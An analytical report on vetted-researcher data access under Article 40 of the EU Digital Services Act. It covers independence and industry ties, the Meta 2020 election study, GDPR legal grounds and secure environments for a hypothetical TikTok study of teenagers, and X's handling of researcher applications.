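The application form seems to allow an applicant to have a potential commercial interest and still be independent. *Example DSA Model Application TikTok*, a fictional application written for students, follows the fields on the Commission's portal. It marks supporting documents on independence as optional but requires a statement that the applicant has disclosed all potential commercial interests and is independent. Asking for both disclosure and independence makes sense only on that reading, which leaves the coordinator to weigh what the applicant has disclosed. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access Supplemental Privacy Statement* refers to documentation demonstrating independence,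 so the regulator evidently expects some applicants to supply more than the statement.

### Grants, consulting and shares

A finished grant from the platform under study should not disqualify a researcher under the regulation's wording, since the researcher no longer has anything to gain from it. One academic's disclosure for *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, lists a research grant from a related company in 2012. Treating that grant as a current interest would be odd. A grant that ended last spring is a harder case, particularly if the researcher hopes for another.

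The DSA sets no cut-off for declaring past commercial interests, but scientific journals do. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors must declare competing interests from the past three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The fictional application declares no employment, consultancy or shares for the past three years. A coordinator would probably accept an applicant who had declared a finished grant from a company, but could reasonably refuse one with a new bid pending with the same company.

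A current grant from the platform's rival may be worse than an old one from the platform itself. The rival gains if the study is damaging, and the data may include advertising prices or test results that it would want to see. If the rival is funding the project, its interest is obviously relevant and the coordinator should refuse the application. If Google funds a researcher's work on medical images while she studies TikTok, the funding probably doesn't disqualify her, because the regulation covers only commercial interests relevant to the specific project. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take a broader view for journals. They count funding from any of the companies they examined, whichever platform the paper is about, because research on social media in general may affect all of those companies.

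Paid consulting for the platform or a competitor is a commercial interest while it lasts. So is paid work for someone suing the platform, though researchers may be less inclined to see it that way. Indirect work is harder to classify. One of the economists on the advertising paper reports consulting through two firms whose clients include Meta and Google. Such a consultant may never have dealt with Meta, but part of their income depends on clients like it. I expect a coordinator would ask what the work was about before deciding.

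A former employee who still holds shares in the company has a current interest, because an unflattering study could cost them money. They can remove this interest by selling the shares before applying. Pension funds raise the same problem to a lesser degree, since most own some shares in large technology companies. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation sets a minimum threshold, so coordinators will have to choose to ignore small indirect holdings or else refuse most academics with a pension.

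### What the word "commercial" leaves out

Money from a government, political party or advocacy group is not commercial, so a researcher who receives it still meets the requirement in Article 40(8)(b) to be independent from commercial interests. Naming the funder satisfies the disclosure requirement in Article 40(8)(c). Nothing in Article 40(8) lets a coordinator refuse an application because of a funder's politics. A ministry could fund a study of who shares opposition posts, or a party could fund research on how its opponents' advertisements reach voters.

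Coordinators could reject the worst of these projects for failing other eligibility conditions. The party's study might ask for more data than any systemic risk justifies, and the ministry's might not meet the confidentiality requirements. A project that an advocacy group funds to support its lawsuit against a platform would be harder to refuse, and perhaps should not be refused if the research is sound.

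The narrow wording has advantages. Governments fund much university research, which a broader rule could exclude. Recital 97 of the DSA covers civil society groups whose research supports their mission, so a rule against funders with a cause would contradict it. Judging funders' politics would also give critics who already call the DSA censorship another argument.

A test of independence from commercial interests also misses dependence that involves no payment. In *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers about their access to platform data, with 180 responses, and interviewed 19 people. They point out that researchers with no platform funding still depend on a platform's willingness to grant access. A scholar whose next project needs a company's cooperation has a reason not to annoy it, and a declaration of commercial interests would not reveal that.

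The delegated regulation has a broader rule for the outside experts whom a coordinator may consult on an application. They must sign a declaration that they have no financial or personal ties to the platform or the applicants, no interest in the outcome and no other conflict of interest. The regulation does not require mediators to sign such a declaration, but the coordinator must verify that they are impartial and independent before agreeing to appoint them.

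It is reasonable to hold advisers to a higher standard than applicants, because advisers help decide between two sides, one of which is the researcher. But the Commission also expects vetted researchers' findings to inform enforcement against platforms, so their non-commercial interests matter too. Disclosing those interests would take applicants little effort.

### The Meta election study

Meta's study of the 2020 US presidential election shows how researchers can take no money from a company and still depend on it. Academics worked with Meta's researchers on experiments in which some Facebook and Instagram users deactivated their accounts and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. The experiments did not reduce polarisation. The team planned 17 papers, and the first four appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

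Meta paid for the study but not for the academics' time. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta claimed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for about three years, following some 350 online meetings, conducting 41 interviews and reading drafts and emails. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called its independence "independence by permission" and did not think the project was a model for future ones.

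In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner described how Meta and the academics divided control of the research. The academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Meta could veto work on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics design new platform changes to test. They could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses, but never held the raw data about individual users.

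They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, explaining that another paper in the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

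The order of publication could reflect Meta's interests or the ease of analysis. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they told Wagner that they expected those papers to show the smallest effects. The first headlines suited Meta, but the academics had their own reason to agree to this order, since experiments were the quickest to analyse.

The most serious dispute is about what Facebook was doing during the experiments. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, report that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election, that these reduced such content during the study period, and that reviewers did not know about them. They compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. If the ordinary algorithm was showing less harmful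 content than usual, the experiments compared the chronological feed with an unusually good alternative.

According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, the academics and their co-authors conceded in a reply that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm differently, but they stood by their findings. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer, also deny that they gave Meta control over how the project coded its variables. In *Reply to González-Bailón et al.*, their critics object to the use of platforms' own classifiers, which outsiders cannot replicate. The critics have the stronger argument on disclosure, because readers needed to know about the temporary measures to interpret the results. But the lack of disclosure doesn't show that Meta designed the measures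 to influence the study, and an election is an obvious time to introduce them.

The unpaid academics would probably have passed Article 40(8)(b), so the condition would not have prevented any of this. The Article 40 procedure would have helped more, because a coordinator could have ordered Meta to hand over data that it preferred to keep, and the academics would have chosen their own questions and order of publication. But Article 40 gives researchers a right only to data, so anyone who wants to run a new experiment that changes what users see will still need the company's permission.

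Vetted researchers also have to trust the data they receive. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that Social Science One, an earlier programme for sharing Facebook data, supplied a dataset that lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Researchers learned this only after producing several papers. There was no sign that Facebook had omitted these users deliberately, but nobody outside the company could have checked the data.

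### How common industry ties are

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues tried to measure these connections in January 2026. They collected 295 papers about social media, by 1,210 authors in total, from seven leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*. They searched public records for authors' ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X within each journal's disclosure period. An author had a tie if they had received funding from one of the companies, worked for it or collaborated with its employees.

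They found that 49% of the papers had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20% made one visible anywhere in the text. This 29-point gap is evidently the source of UC Irvine's headline, *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), though the sample covers only prominent journals. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

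About a third of the academic editors also had such ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names were public. Assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, the study estimates that 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is less certain than the 49%, because reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

These numbers do not measure how many researchers would fail the DSA's test. A paper counts if even one co-author has a tie, and the most common tie was past collaboration, which need not involve money. But public records miss much company funding. When the team compared them with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

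The study also did not test whether ties change findings. It found more ties than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and fewer in research on how platforms behave. Companies may be steering researchers towards users' faults, or they may support people who already study those faults. Research in other fields gives some reason for concern about findings too. The review *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* found that studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely to reach conclusions that favoured meat. There is no comparable figure yet for social media research.

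### The cost of a strict rule

The main objection to a strict independence rule is that it excludes the people who know most. Former employees know what data a platform keeps, which helps when applicants must describe data they have never seen. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found that authors with three or more papers in their sample were likely to have an industry tie, and that those with six or more almost always did. Barring everyone with such a tie would exclude many of the field's most prominent scholars.

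But only 21% of the authors had any tie, and the most connected tenth accounted for 79% of all years of company support. The great majority of researchers who publish social media studies in top journals would therefore be unaffected. Some of the prominent scholars may also owe their prominence to data that companies gave them. If so, their expertise comes partly from that access, and wider access under Article 40 should produce more experts without ties.

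A strict rule can also favour researchers at rich universities. The academics in the Meta project could afford to refuse payment because their universities had the money for research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner doubts that scholars in many other countries could do the same.

Critics of industry influence such as Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in their 2025 article, reject an "absolute firewall", partly because collaboration gives academics data that they could not otherwise obtain. That argument will weaken if researchers start to get data through Article 40. Two researchers on the 2026 study disclose that they belong to a centre that has received funding and cloud computing credits from Microsoft, and that they once gave a paid talk at Amazon. A coordinator who read the independence requirement literally could therefore refuse their request for data from LinkedIn, which Microsoft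 owns, to study the industry influence they have documented.

A workable rule would bar applicants with current financial interests in the platform or its competitors and require the rest to declare any from the past five years, the longest of the journals' periods. Coordinators could adopt it as part of the common criteria that the Commission has encouraged them to develop. They could also ask applicants for permission to publish the declared interests and the project's funders next to the overview on the portal, so that readers would not have to rely on disclosures in the paper.

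## Security, confidentiality and data protection

Researchers with no commercial ties can still be careless with data, so Article 40(8)(d) of the DSA requires applicants to show that they can keep the requested data secure and confidential and protect any personal data. Security means preventing break-ins, losses and unauthorised copying. Confidentiality mainly protects the platform, whose trade secrets the data may reveal. Data protection is for the people the data describe, who usually don't know they are being studied.

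The safeguards an applicant needs depend on how sensitive the data is. Monthly totals of removed posts identify nobody, so a university's ordinary storage should be enough. The viewing histories of thousands of people can reveal their illnesses and politics, so a coordinator will expect much stronger safeguards.

### What the application has to show

Under Article 8(e) of the European Commission's delegated regulation, applicants must identify the risks to confidentiality, security and personal data. They must also describe the technical, legal and organisational measures they will take and, where possible, suggest access modalities. When the coordinator sets the modalities under Article 9, it has to consider:

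- network security, encryption, access controls, backups and plans for responding to an incident;
- how long the team will store the data and how it will destroy them;
- internal reviews and limits on who may see or share the data;
- any contract that the researcher and the platform propose to sign;
- the training that applicants have had in data security and data protection;
- whether the work needs a secure processing environment.

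The coordinator weighs these factors case by case, and the regulation sets no minimum standard for any of them, so applicants have to guess how much is enough. A coordinator could approve a team whose members had no training, whereas the UK's accredited-researcher schemes make training compulsory. An application is much easier to assess if it names the server, lists the account holders, sets a deletion date and identifies who will respond to a break-in than if it only promises to store the data safely.

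Coimisiún na Meán accepts measures that applicants already have in place or will put in place later, so a team doesn't have to build a secure system for data it may never receive. It does need some evidence that it could build one.

### How the data reach the researchers

A coordinator can order a direct transfer, in which the platform sends the files through an interface or an encrypted connection and the researchers store them on their own systems. The researchers can then combine the data with other sources and work at their own pace. They are also solely responsible for storage, since neither the Irish regulator nor the European Commission will hold the data for them.

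Alternatively, the coordinator can order the platform to place the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers log in and run their analyses but cannot take the data out. The platform or a third party may operate it. The regulation also allows other arrangements that the platform sets up, which could presumably include the platform's staff running the researchers' code and returning the results.

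If the coordinator chooses a secure environment, Article 9(5) of the delegated regulation obliges it to ask for documents attesting that the operator:

1. sets access conditions that minimise the risk of anyone reading, copying, changing or removing data without permission;
2. gives vetted researchers individual accounts that open only the data in the reasoned request;
3. keeps logs that identify who used the environment, for as long as an audit of their work might need them;
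4. provides enough computing power for the project;
5. monitors whether the other four measures are working.

The guarantee of computing power is for researchers' benefit, because without it a platform could comply with a request for a billion records but supply a machine too slow to analyse them.

None of the five guarantees protects researchers from the operator. The delegated regulation takes its definition of a secure processing environment from the EU's 2022 Data Governance Act, which lets the operator supervise everything users do with the data, including exports. If the platform is the operator, its staff could follow an investigation of their own company as it develops and see the findings before anyone else. The regulation does not forbid the operator to read results and sets no deadline for releasing them, so staff could also take weeks to release a table.

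Article 15 helps researchers somewhat by barring platforms from adding conditions on personal data to those in the reasoned request. Applicants would benefit from asking the coordinator to write the rules on exports into that request. A third-party operator avoids most of the problem, but the regulation doesn't specify who would pay for one.

### Guidance on personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any data about an identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, issues guidance on interpreting it. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September 2026, gives researchers no guidance on Article 40 of the DSA. Respondents to the consultation had complained about this gap in the 2025 draft.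 In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) replies that it will address Article 40 separately. It gives no date, and its work programme for 2026 and 2027, adopted in February, has no item on the subject (EDPB, 2026).

The changes from the draft concern the platforms' own duties, but two of them may affect which data exist for researchers to request. While a user has chosen a feed without profiling, the platform should not profile that user for recommendations, so it may hold less data about them. The EDPB also now accepts that a platform may have a legal basis outside the DSA for storing a child's age or age range, on which its draft was more restrictive. Child safety research depends on knowing which users are children.

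The most useful guidance for now is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), published for comment in April. The draft covers all kinds of research, including medical trials, but not the EU and national laws that add to the GDPR, so it cannot settle how the GDPR's rules combine with the DSA's.

The GDPR's meaning of "scientific research" may change. The EDPB's draft presumes that research meeting all six factors of its test is scientific, but the definition proposed in the Digital Omnibus could supersede that test. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, expects that other EU laws might then rely on the new definition. The EU's legislators had not yet begun negotiations in late November 2026, when Science Europe asked them in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* to define research by its methods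 and to include studies that check earlier results.

### Legal grounds for using the data

Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" and must have a legal ground for using it. The platform and the researchers' institution would probably be separate controllers, each with its own duties. Talus (2026), the chair of the EDPB, took that view in a letter about a related case, where another EU law obliges Google to share search data with rival search engines. The delegated regulation fits this reading because it provides different legal grounds for each side.

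| Who uses the data | Ground for ordinary personal data | Extra ground for sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, when it hands them over | Legal obligation, Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR | Substantial public interest, Article 9(2)(g) |
| Researchers, when they study them | Public-interest task, Article 6(1)(e), or legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f) | Substantial public interest, Article 9(2)(g), or scientific research, Article 9(2)(j) |

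Consent is not on the list, and asking millions of users for it would hardly be practical anyway.

A public university will normally rely on its public-interest task, which a law must assign to it. The EDPB mentions Finnish, French and Swedish examples of such laws. A private body can use the same ground if such a law covers it. Other applicants, including most NGOs, can rely on legitimate interests, but they must then weigh the value of the research against its effect on the people in the data. The EDPB's draft lets them give research significant weight, but safeguards count in the balance only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires.

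Universities outside the EU cannot use a public-interest task under non-EU law as their legal basis for processing personal data, so the state university in Ohio that passed the affiliation test would probably need to rely on legitimate interests.

Sensitive data include information about health, religion, sexual orientation and political opinions, and data from which someone could deduce such things. A list of watched videos will therefore nearly always count as sensitive. Both extra grounds for sensitive data require a law that provides specific safeguards. According to the recitals of the delegated regulation, the regulation itself meets this requirement for the substantial public interest ground. But that statement comes in a passage about the platform's duties, and it is not clear that it also covers what researchers do afterwards. The EDPB's draft cites the passage in a footnote on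 research laws, but the EDPB adds that it has not analysed any of the laws listed. Cautious applicants can also cite a national research law, if their country has one.

Researchers who get personal data from someone else must also inform the people concerned. A team that receives records without names cannot contact them individually. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, for instance because there are so many. The EDPB reads the exception narrowly and still expects a public notice, such as a web page. It also suggests that the data's supplier could pass on the researchers' notice. A platform could easily show the notice in its app, although the delegated regulation does not require it to.

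Researchers still have these duties when the data is kept in a secure environment. In one of the EDPB's examples, a retail analytics company holds all the data and does all the processing for a university's study. The university is still the controller because it chose the purpose, the method and the data.

Many applicants will also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. The delegated regulation mentions one only as an example of evidence, but the GDPR requires one for large-scale use of sensitive data, so most studies of individual feeds will need an assessment. Under the EDPB's draft, researchers should also consider harms other than loss of privacy, such as discrimination and stigma, and effects on relatives and friends.

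If the data will leave the European Economic Area (EEA), the reasoned request has to address the transfer. The platform and the researchers need a mechanism that the GDPR recognises, such as an EU decision that the destination country protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses approved by the Commission. Logging in to a server in Dublin from outside the EEA generally counts as a transfer too, so using a secure environment does not avoid this step. A coordinator may give the need to check the transfer arrangement as a reason for taking longer than 80 working days.

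### A worked example: what teenagers see

Suppose researchers at a German public university want to know whether TikTok shows more and more self-harm content to teenagers who linger on such content. They request six months of feed histories for 50,000 users aged 13 to 17. Each record lists the video, when it was shown, how long the user watched it and why the algorithm chose it. If each teenager saw 100 videos a day, the dataset would have about 900 million records.

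Under the EDPB's draft, researchers should use anonymous data whenever it would serve their purpose. Totals would show how much self-harm content teenagers see, but not whether the same teenager sees more of it over time. The draft gives following individuals as one example of a reason to use pseudonymised data instead, in which codes replace names and someone other than the researchers keeps the key.

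Pseudonymised data are still personal data, and viewing histories are unusually easy to recognise. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had published without customers' names. They found that eight ratings and their approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of customers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. In this example each teenager would have about 18,000 viewing records, and a classmate who remembered a few shared videos might be able to identify a teenager's history.

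The EDPB has recently been more flexible about similar data. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EDPB called Google's click data "highly unique" but still accepted a form of anonymisation that relies partly on contracts. Talus's letter warns that the approach may not carry over to other cases, so the team should not count on it.

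| Risk | Safeguard | Cost to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recognises a teenager from a series of videos | TikTok keeps the key to the codes and rounds viewing times to the hour; the team promises not to identify anyone | Less detail about single sessions |
| A history reveals an eating disorder or a teenager's sexuality | Subject labels replace links to most videos | The team depends on TikTok's labels |
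| A team member copies the data | Secure environment, individual accounts, logs and training | Harder to add data from other sources |
| A published table exposes a small group | No figures based on fewer than ten users | Rare patterns may disappear |
| The data outlast the project | Fixed deletion date | Nobody can recheck the results later |

The university can rely on its public-interest task as a legal ground and, for the sensitive data, on the research clause in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, one of the laws the EDPB lists. It must carry out an impact assessment and should publish a notice that teenagers can understand.

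TikTok may hold little more age data than the birth dates that users entered, some of them false. Under the EDPB's final guidelines, platforms should not permanently store an age estimate on the basis of the DSA's child protection article alone. If the team requests verified ages, TikTok could seek an amendment on the valid ground that it does not have them. It would be safer to request declared ages and allow for the errors.

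The coordinator may also ask whether the team needs full histories. TikTok could calculate how many self-harm videos each coded user saw per week. That would be 26 numbers per teenager instead of 18,000 records, and it would still show whether exposure rises. But the team would then have to trust TikTok's counts and accept its definition of self-harm content, which is part of what the team wants to test. As a compromise, the team could request weekly counts for everyone and full histories for a small sample, then use the sample to check the counts.

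The full histories would most likely be made available in a secure environment that releases only checked tables, preferably run by a third party for the reasons already given. A direct transfer seems unlikely, because only the team's own systems would then protect the data. The Irish coordinator could consult the Irish data protection authority before deciding, and probably would where children's data is involved. These predictions are based on the rules, and there is no reported approval to check them against.

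### The platform's trade secrets

TikTok could also object that a rival might use the histories to reconstruct how its recommendation system works. Trade secrets are a valid ground for requesting an amendment, but under the delegated regulation's recitals, commercial considerations can only change how access is given, not lead to automatic refusal.

TikTok's objection therefore weakens as the safeguards improve. Researchers who analyse the data in a controlled environment and export only tables cannot pass the raw data to a competitor. Older data would also reveal less about the current system. If the team wanted advertising prices, the coordinator could order the platform to supply price bands instead of exact amounts. AI developers who worry about outsiders copying their models' weights face a similar choice between refusing access and controlling it.

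A platform might still persuade a coordinator that no modality would protect a particular secret, and the coordinator could then accept other data that the platform proposes under Article 40(6). The coordinator must already consider trade secrets when it first sets the modalities, so an amendment request should contain something new. Hogan Lovells' *Who gets to see inside?* (2025), a law firm's overview of the rules, notes that the modalities platforms suggest in their catalogues may still influence the coordinator. A platform that labels everything in its catalogue as highly sensitive could therefore make strict conditions the starting point for every request.

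The firm also mentions the industry's fear of "fishing expeditions", meaning broad requests without a clear aim. A precise request reduces the danger to trade secrets because it exposes less of the system. Researchers, however, worry that requests will have to be too precise, since they cannot always specify in advance what they need to detect a risk that nobody yet understands.

Platforms can object again after the request is final. They must supply codebooks and technical documentation, but if doing so would create a significant vulnerability, they may notify the coordinator and, where possible, offer alternative information. The delegated regulation sets no deadline or decision procedure for this step, so a platform could deliver the data on time but dispute the documentation that explains them for months.

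### Strictness and its costs

The ban on showing data to reviewers and other outsiders harms the research itself most. Reviewers can read the code and the exported tables, but they cannot run the code on the real records to check that it does what the paper claims. Some errors show up only in the data. For example, Facebook's Social Science One dataset left out US users whose political leanings the company could not detect, about half of its US users.

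The ban on using the data for a second project also burdens researchers. If the team in the example happened to notice that the same teenagers were seeing gambling advertisements, it would have to apply again to study this, and might wait another 80 working days.

The GDPR does not require either ban. It presumes that further research is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, although the researchers still need a legal ground. The EDPB's draft accepts longer storage for later projects and lists reproducibility and review of research data among the reasons a supplier might keep a pseudonymised copy. The bans come from the DSA's system, which ties permission to named people and one project.

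Safeguards also take time and money. Large universities already employ the legal, security and data protection staff that applicants need, while smaller bodies may have to hire them. Secure environments could narrow this gap, because a team with direct access needs its own protected storage, but users of a secure environment need little more than a connection and an account. That advantage disappears if researchers have to pay the operator.

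The argument for strict rules rests on what happened to the Cambridge Analytica data after they left Facebook. In 2015 Facebook asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and accepted written assurances that they had. In 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. Contracts and deletion plans work only if people comply, and nobody can retrieve every copy of a file that has spread. The data that Article 40 covers can be far more intimate than answers to a personality quiz, and the users never agreed to take part in a study. A serious leak early on would also give platforms a strong argument against the system.

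This justifies the strict rules on copying and on who may log in, especially for data about children, but it gives much less support to the ban on reviewers. A reviewer who logged in to the same environment for a week, with an individual account and no way to export data, would add very little risk. Coordinators may feel that they cannot allow this under the current rules because the reviewer has not been vetted. The Commission could create a short procedure for reviewers.

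Until it does, a team could partly remedy the problem by including in its application a colleague at another university whose only job is to rerun the analysis independently before publication. At least one person outside the core team would then have seen the data, though that colleague would not be a neutral reviewer, having agreed to join the project.

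## Public data: when the platform decides who is a researcher

Coordinators vet applicants only for non-public data. For public data, the platform's own staff decide who qualifies under Article 40(12) of the DSA, and many applicants hope to show that the platform does harm.

### Who qualifies

Article 40(12) covers researchers "including those affiliated to not for profit bodies, organisations and associations". The word "including" allows for people with no organisation, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X, confirms that reading. Freelance data scientists and investigative journalists can therefore apply for public data, although they would fail the affiliation test for non-public data. As with non-public data, they can live anywhere. They must still meet the conditions on independence, funding, data security and necessity.

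Dropping the affiliation condition widens access but makes applications harder to check. A coordinator can start from a university's letter, while a platform assessing a freelancer may have little more than the applicant's own account.

### How X treated its applicants

The decision against X is the most detailed account so far of how a platform vetted researchers. A committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy in January 2026, and the Commission released its own version in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Much of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024.

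Article 40(12) applied to X from 28 August 2023. For the next ten weeks, X had no process for assessing researchers. It told the Commission that researchers could have bought access to its commercial API or written to a general email address for questions about EU rules. None of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known they could use the email address. The commercial "Pro" tier cost $5,000 a month. A cheaper tier covered 10,000 posts a month, on a service where users publish several hundred million a day.

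X ended free academic access in spring 2023, and between April and November more than a hundred research projects, some with EU grants, stopped or stalled. Researchers who later regained access could not fully recover the missing data, because posts containing disinformation or hate speech often disappear within weeks.

X opened an application form on 9 November 2023, after the Commission asked about its arrangements. It received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none of them before 26 January 2024. By May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%, a figure Marsh and Seiling found unredacted in the committee's copy.

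On its application form, X asked for much more than the law requires. Applicants must by law disclose how their research is funded, but X also asked for "indirect" sources of funding, details of the organisation's board members, shareholders and grant recipients, and its links to other "networks, or causes". Two researchers told the Commission they suspected that X was mapping who funds the whole field, which was plausible because X had recently sued civil society researchers who criticised it.

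X also refused people on grounds that Article 40(12) does not contain. In an internal checklist, it told staff to reject applicants who lacked a certain kind of affiliation. It turned down at least two researchers only because they worked outside the EU, although it had known this from the day they applied and one of them had answered its questions for four months.

X refused other applications because of the purpose of the research. It interpreted the requirement to use data "solely" for research on systemic risks to mean that the whole project had to be only about risks in the EU. The Commission listed 12 applications that X had rejected for this reason alone, although they appeared to meet the requirement. One successful applicant deliberately wrote a proposal on election misinformation that was meant to be "impossible for X to reject", but X still asked three times for confirmation that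 the study would not cover misinformation more broadly.

Three employees reviewed the applications alongside their other duties, and X gave the Commission no indication that they knew the research field. Applicants sometimes waited more than a month for a reply, while X expected them to answer within two weeks. Most refusals used a template that named a condition without explaining how the applicant had failed to meet it, and came from an address that nobody monitored. Some researchers decided that applying was a waste of time, and two told the Commission they were "not entirely sure the game is fair".

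### Refusals at other platforms

No public body counts refusals across platforms the way the Commission did for X. The nearest substitute is the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a joint project of the European New School of Digital Studies and the Weizenbaum Institute, which asks researchers to report what happened to their applications. According to TooLongDidntRead's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, the Collaboratory had tracked 46 applications, of which platforms approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, and X had rejected 11 of 23.

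In a March 2026 talk, the project's staff described a wider gap, with X rejecting about three quarters of applications and TikTok approving about three quarters (Bruns's notes on the talk, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, 2026). These shares depend partly on whether pending applications are counted. Reporting is voluntary, and the project's coordinator, LK Seiling, expects the true rejection rate to be higher. X's own records also suggest a higher rate, since they show that it accepted 4.7% of applications. X may also have become less strict after the Commission's preliminary findings in July 2024.

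According to the talk, several other platforms' forms ask for information that the DSA does not require, and some platforms refuse applications for reasons that the DSA rules out. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) likewise treats the narrow reading of "solely" as a common ground for denial, not one peculiar to X. Online marketplaces may also obstruct access. *Exposing Very Large Online Marketplace Platforms’ Deliberate Frustration of Data Access Requests* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk by Giada Marino, who studies the risks that such services pose to minors. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Santini and others in which platforms delayed or refused requests.

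Refusal rates also leave out everyone who never applied. In a survey of 180 researchers, Mimizuka and colleagues asked why respondents had not sought data from each platform. For X, 15 found the application process problematic and only one was not interested in the data. Twelve found the process problematic for Meta's Content Library, a search tool for public posts on its services, and ten did for TikTok. For Google Search, 22 had not known that they could request data. Most of those who did apply to platforms had been refused or had received no answer by the time of the survey.

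*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) is a broader audit, but it is of limited use here. Two researchers rated each of 19 designated services against eight provisions of Article 40, using the service's published documents and reports about it. Their ratings agreed 78% of the time before discussion. The audit period ended in December 2024, ten months before anyone could apply for non-public data, and several of the eight provisions concern only that route. Burnat and Davidson also report that X offered researchers nothing beyond its paid tiers, although by then X was giving free access to the few it approved.

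### What approved researchers receive

X gave approved researchers access to its "Pro" tier for six months. Mimizuka and colleagues report that this tier covers a million posts a month, a tenth of what Burnat and Davidson record for the free academic programme that Twitter launched in 2021. The Commission upheld the complaint about volume but not the one about duration.

X's terms of service also banned scraping (the automated copying of pages) without written consent. Its agreement for API users barred researchers from passing on the data, "including any derivatives thereof", to anyone except people in their own organisation who were needed for the research. Read literally, that could stop a team from sharing a dataset with co-authors at another university, and perhaps from publishing tables.

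TikTok and Meta have accepted more researchers, but their tools leave out much of what users see. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit that used automated accounts to browse Instagram and TikTok around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. The audit team recorded every post the platforms recommended to these accounts, then searched for the same posts through the official research tools.

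Meta's tool excludes accounts below a certain number of followers, which left out 49% of the Instagram posts. Stories and live streams vanish after 24 hours, before the tools collect them. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was about double for political posts. The tools also omit labels showing that a platform has restricted a post or marked it as made by AI. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of popular posts can use them all.

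A researcher studying harmful content therefore receives a sample from which the platform has removed many of the most harmful posts. These removals would not appear in refusal rates, and fairer vetting would not fix the problem. Bekavac and Palmieri trace it to the DSA's failure to define "publicly accessible". Meta has changed its own definition three times since it launched the tool.

### The platforms' case for screening

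Platforms have reasons to check who is asking for data. Posts have become valuable for training AI models, as Mimizuka and colleagues point out, and a right to free bulk data would be worth abusing. An AI company or a marketing firm could describe its project as research on misinformation and get free access to data that X sells for $5,000 a month. Article 40(12) does not require applicants to belong to an institution, so a political consultancy can apply as easily as a doctoral student.

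Privacy law also gives platforms a reason to restrict access. A platform that sends users' data to the wrong person may be liable under the GDPR even if each post is public, since a searchable archive of someone's posts reveals more than any one of them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle privacy charges in the United States. X cited data protection to justify refusing researchers outside the EU, and the Commission replied that X is responsible for making such transfers lawful. TikTok has argued that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

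These concerns justify questions about funding, commercial clients and data storage, which the four conditions that still apply cover, but not refusing people because of where they live or because they have no employer. X's appeal to confidentiality is particularly weak because it sold equivalent access to any customer who paid.

The platforms' best argument for vetting applicants themselves is that people might pose as researchers. That risk justifies checking identities, but it doesn't show that platforms should do the checking. A neutral body could verify each applicant once for all platforms, but the DSA provides no such body for public data.

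### Regulator and platform as gatekeepers

| | Coordinator (non-public data) | Platform (public data) |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the research | No commercial stake; shares blame if data leak | Its own conduct is under study |
| Deadline | 80 working days, extendable | "Without undue delay" |
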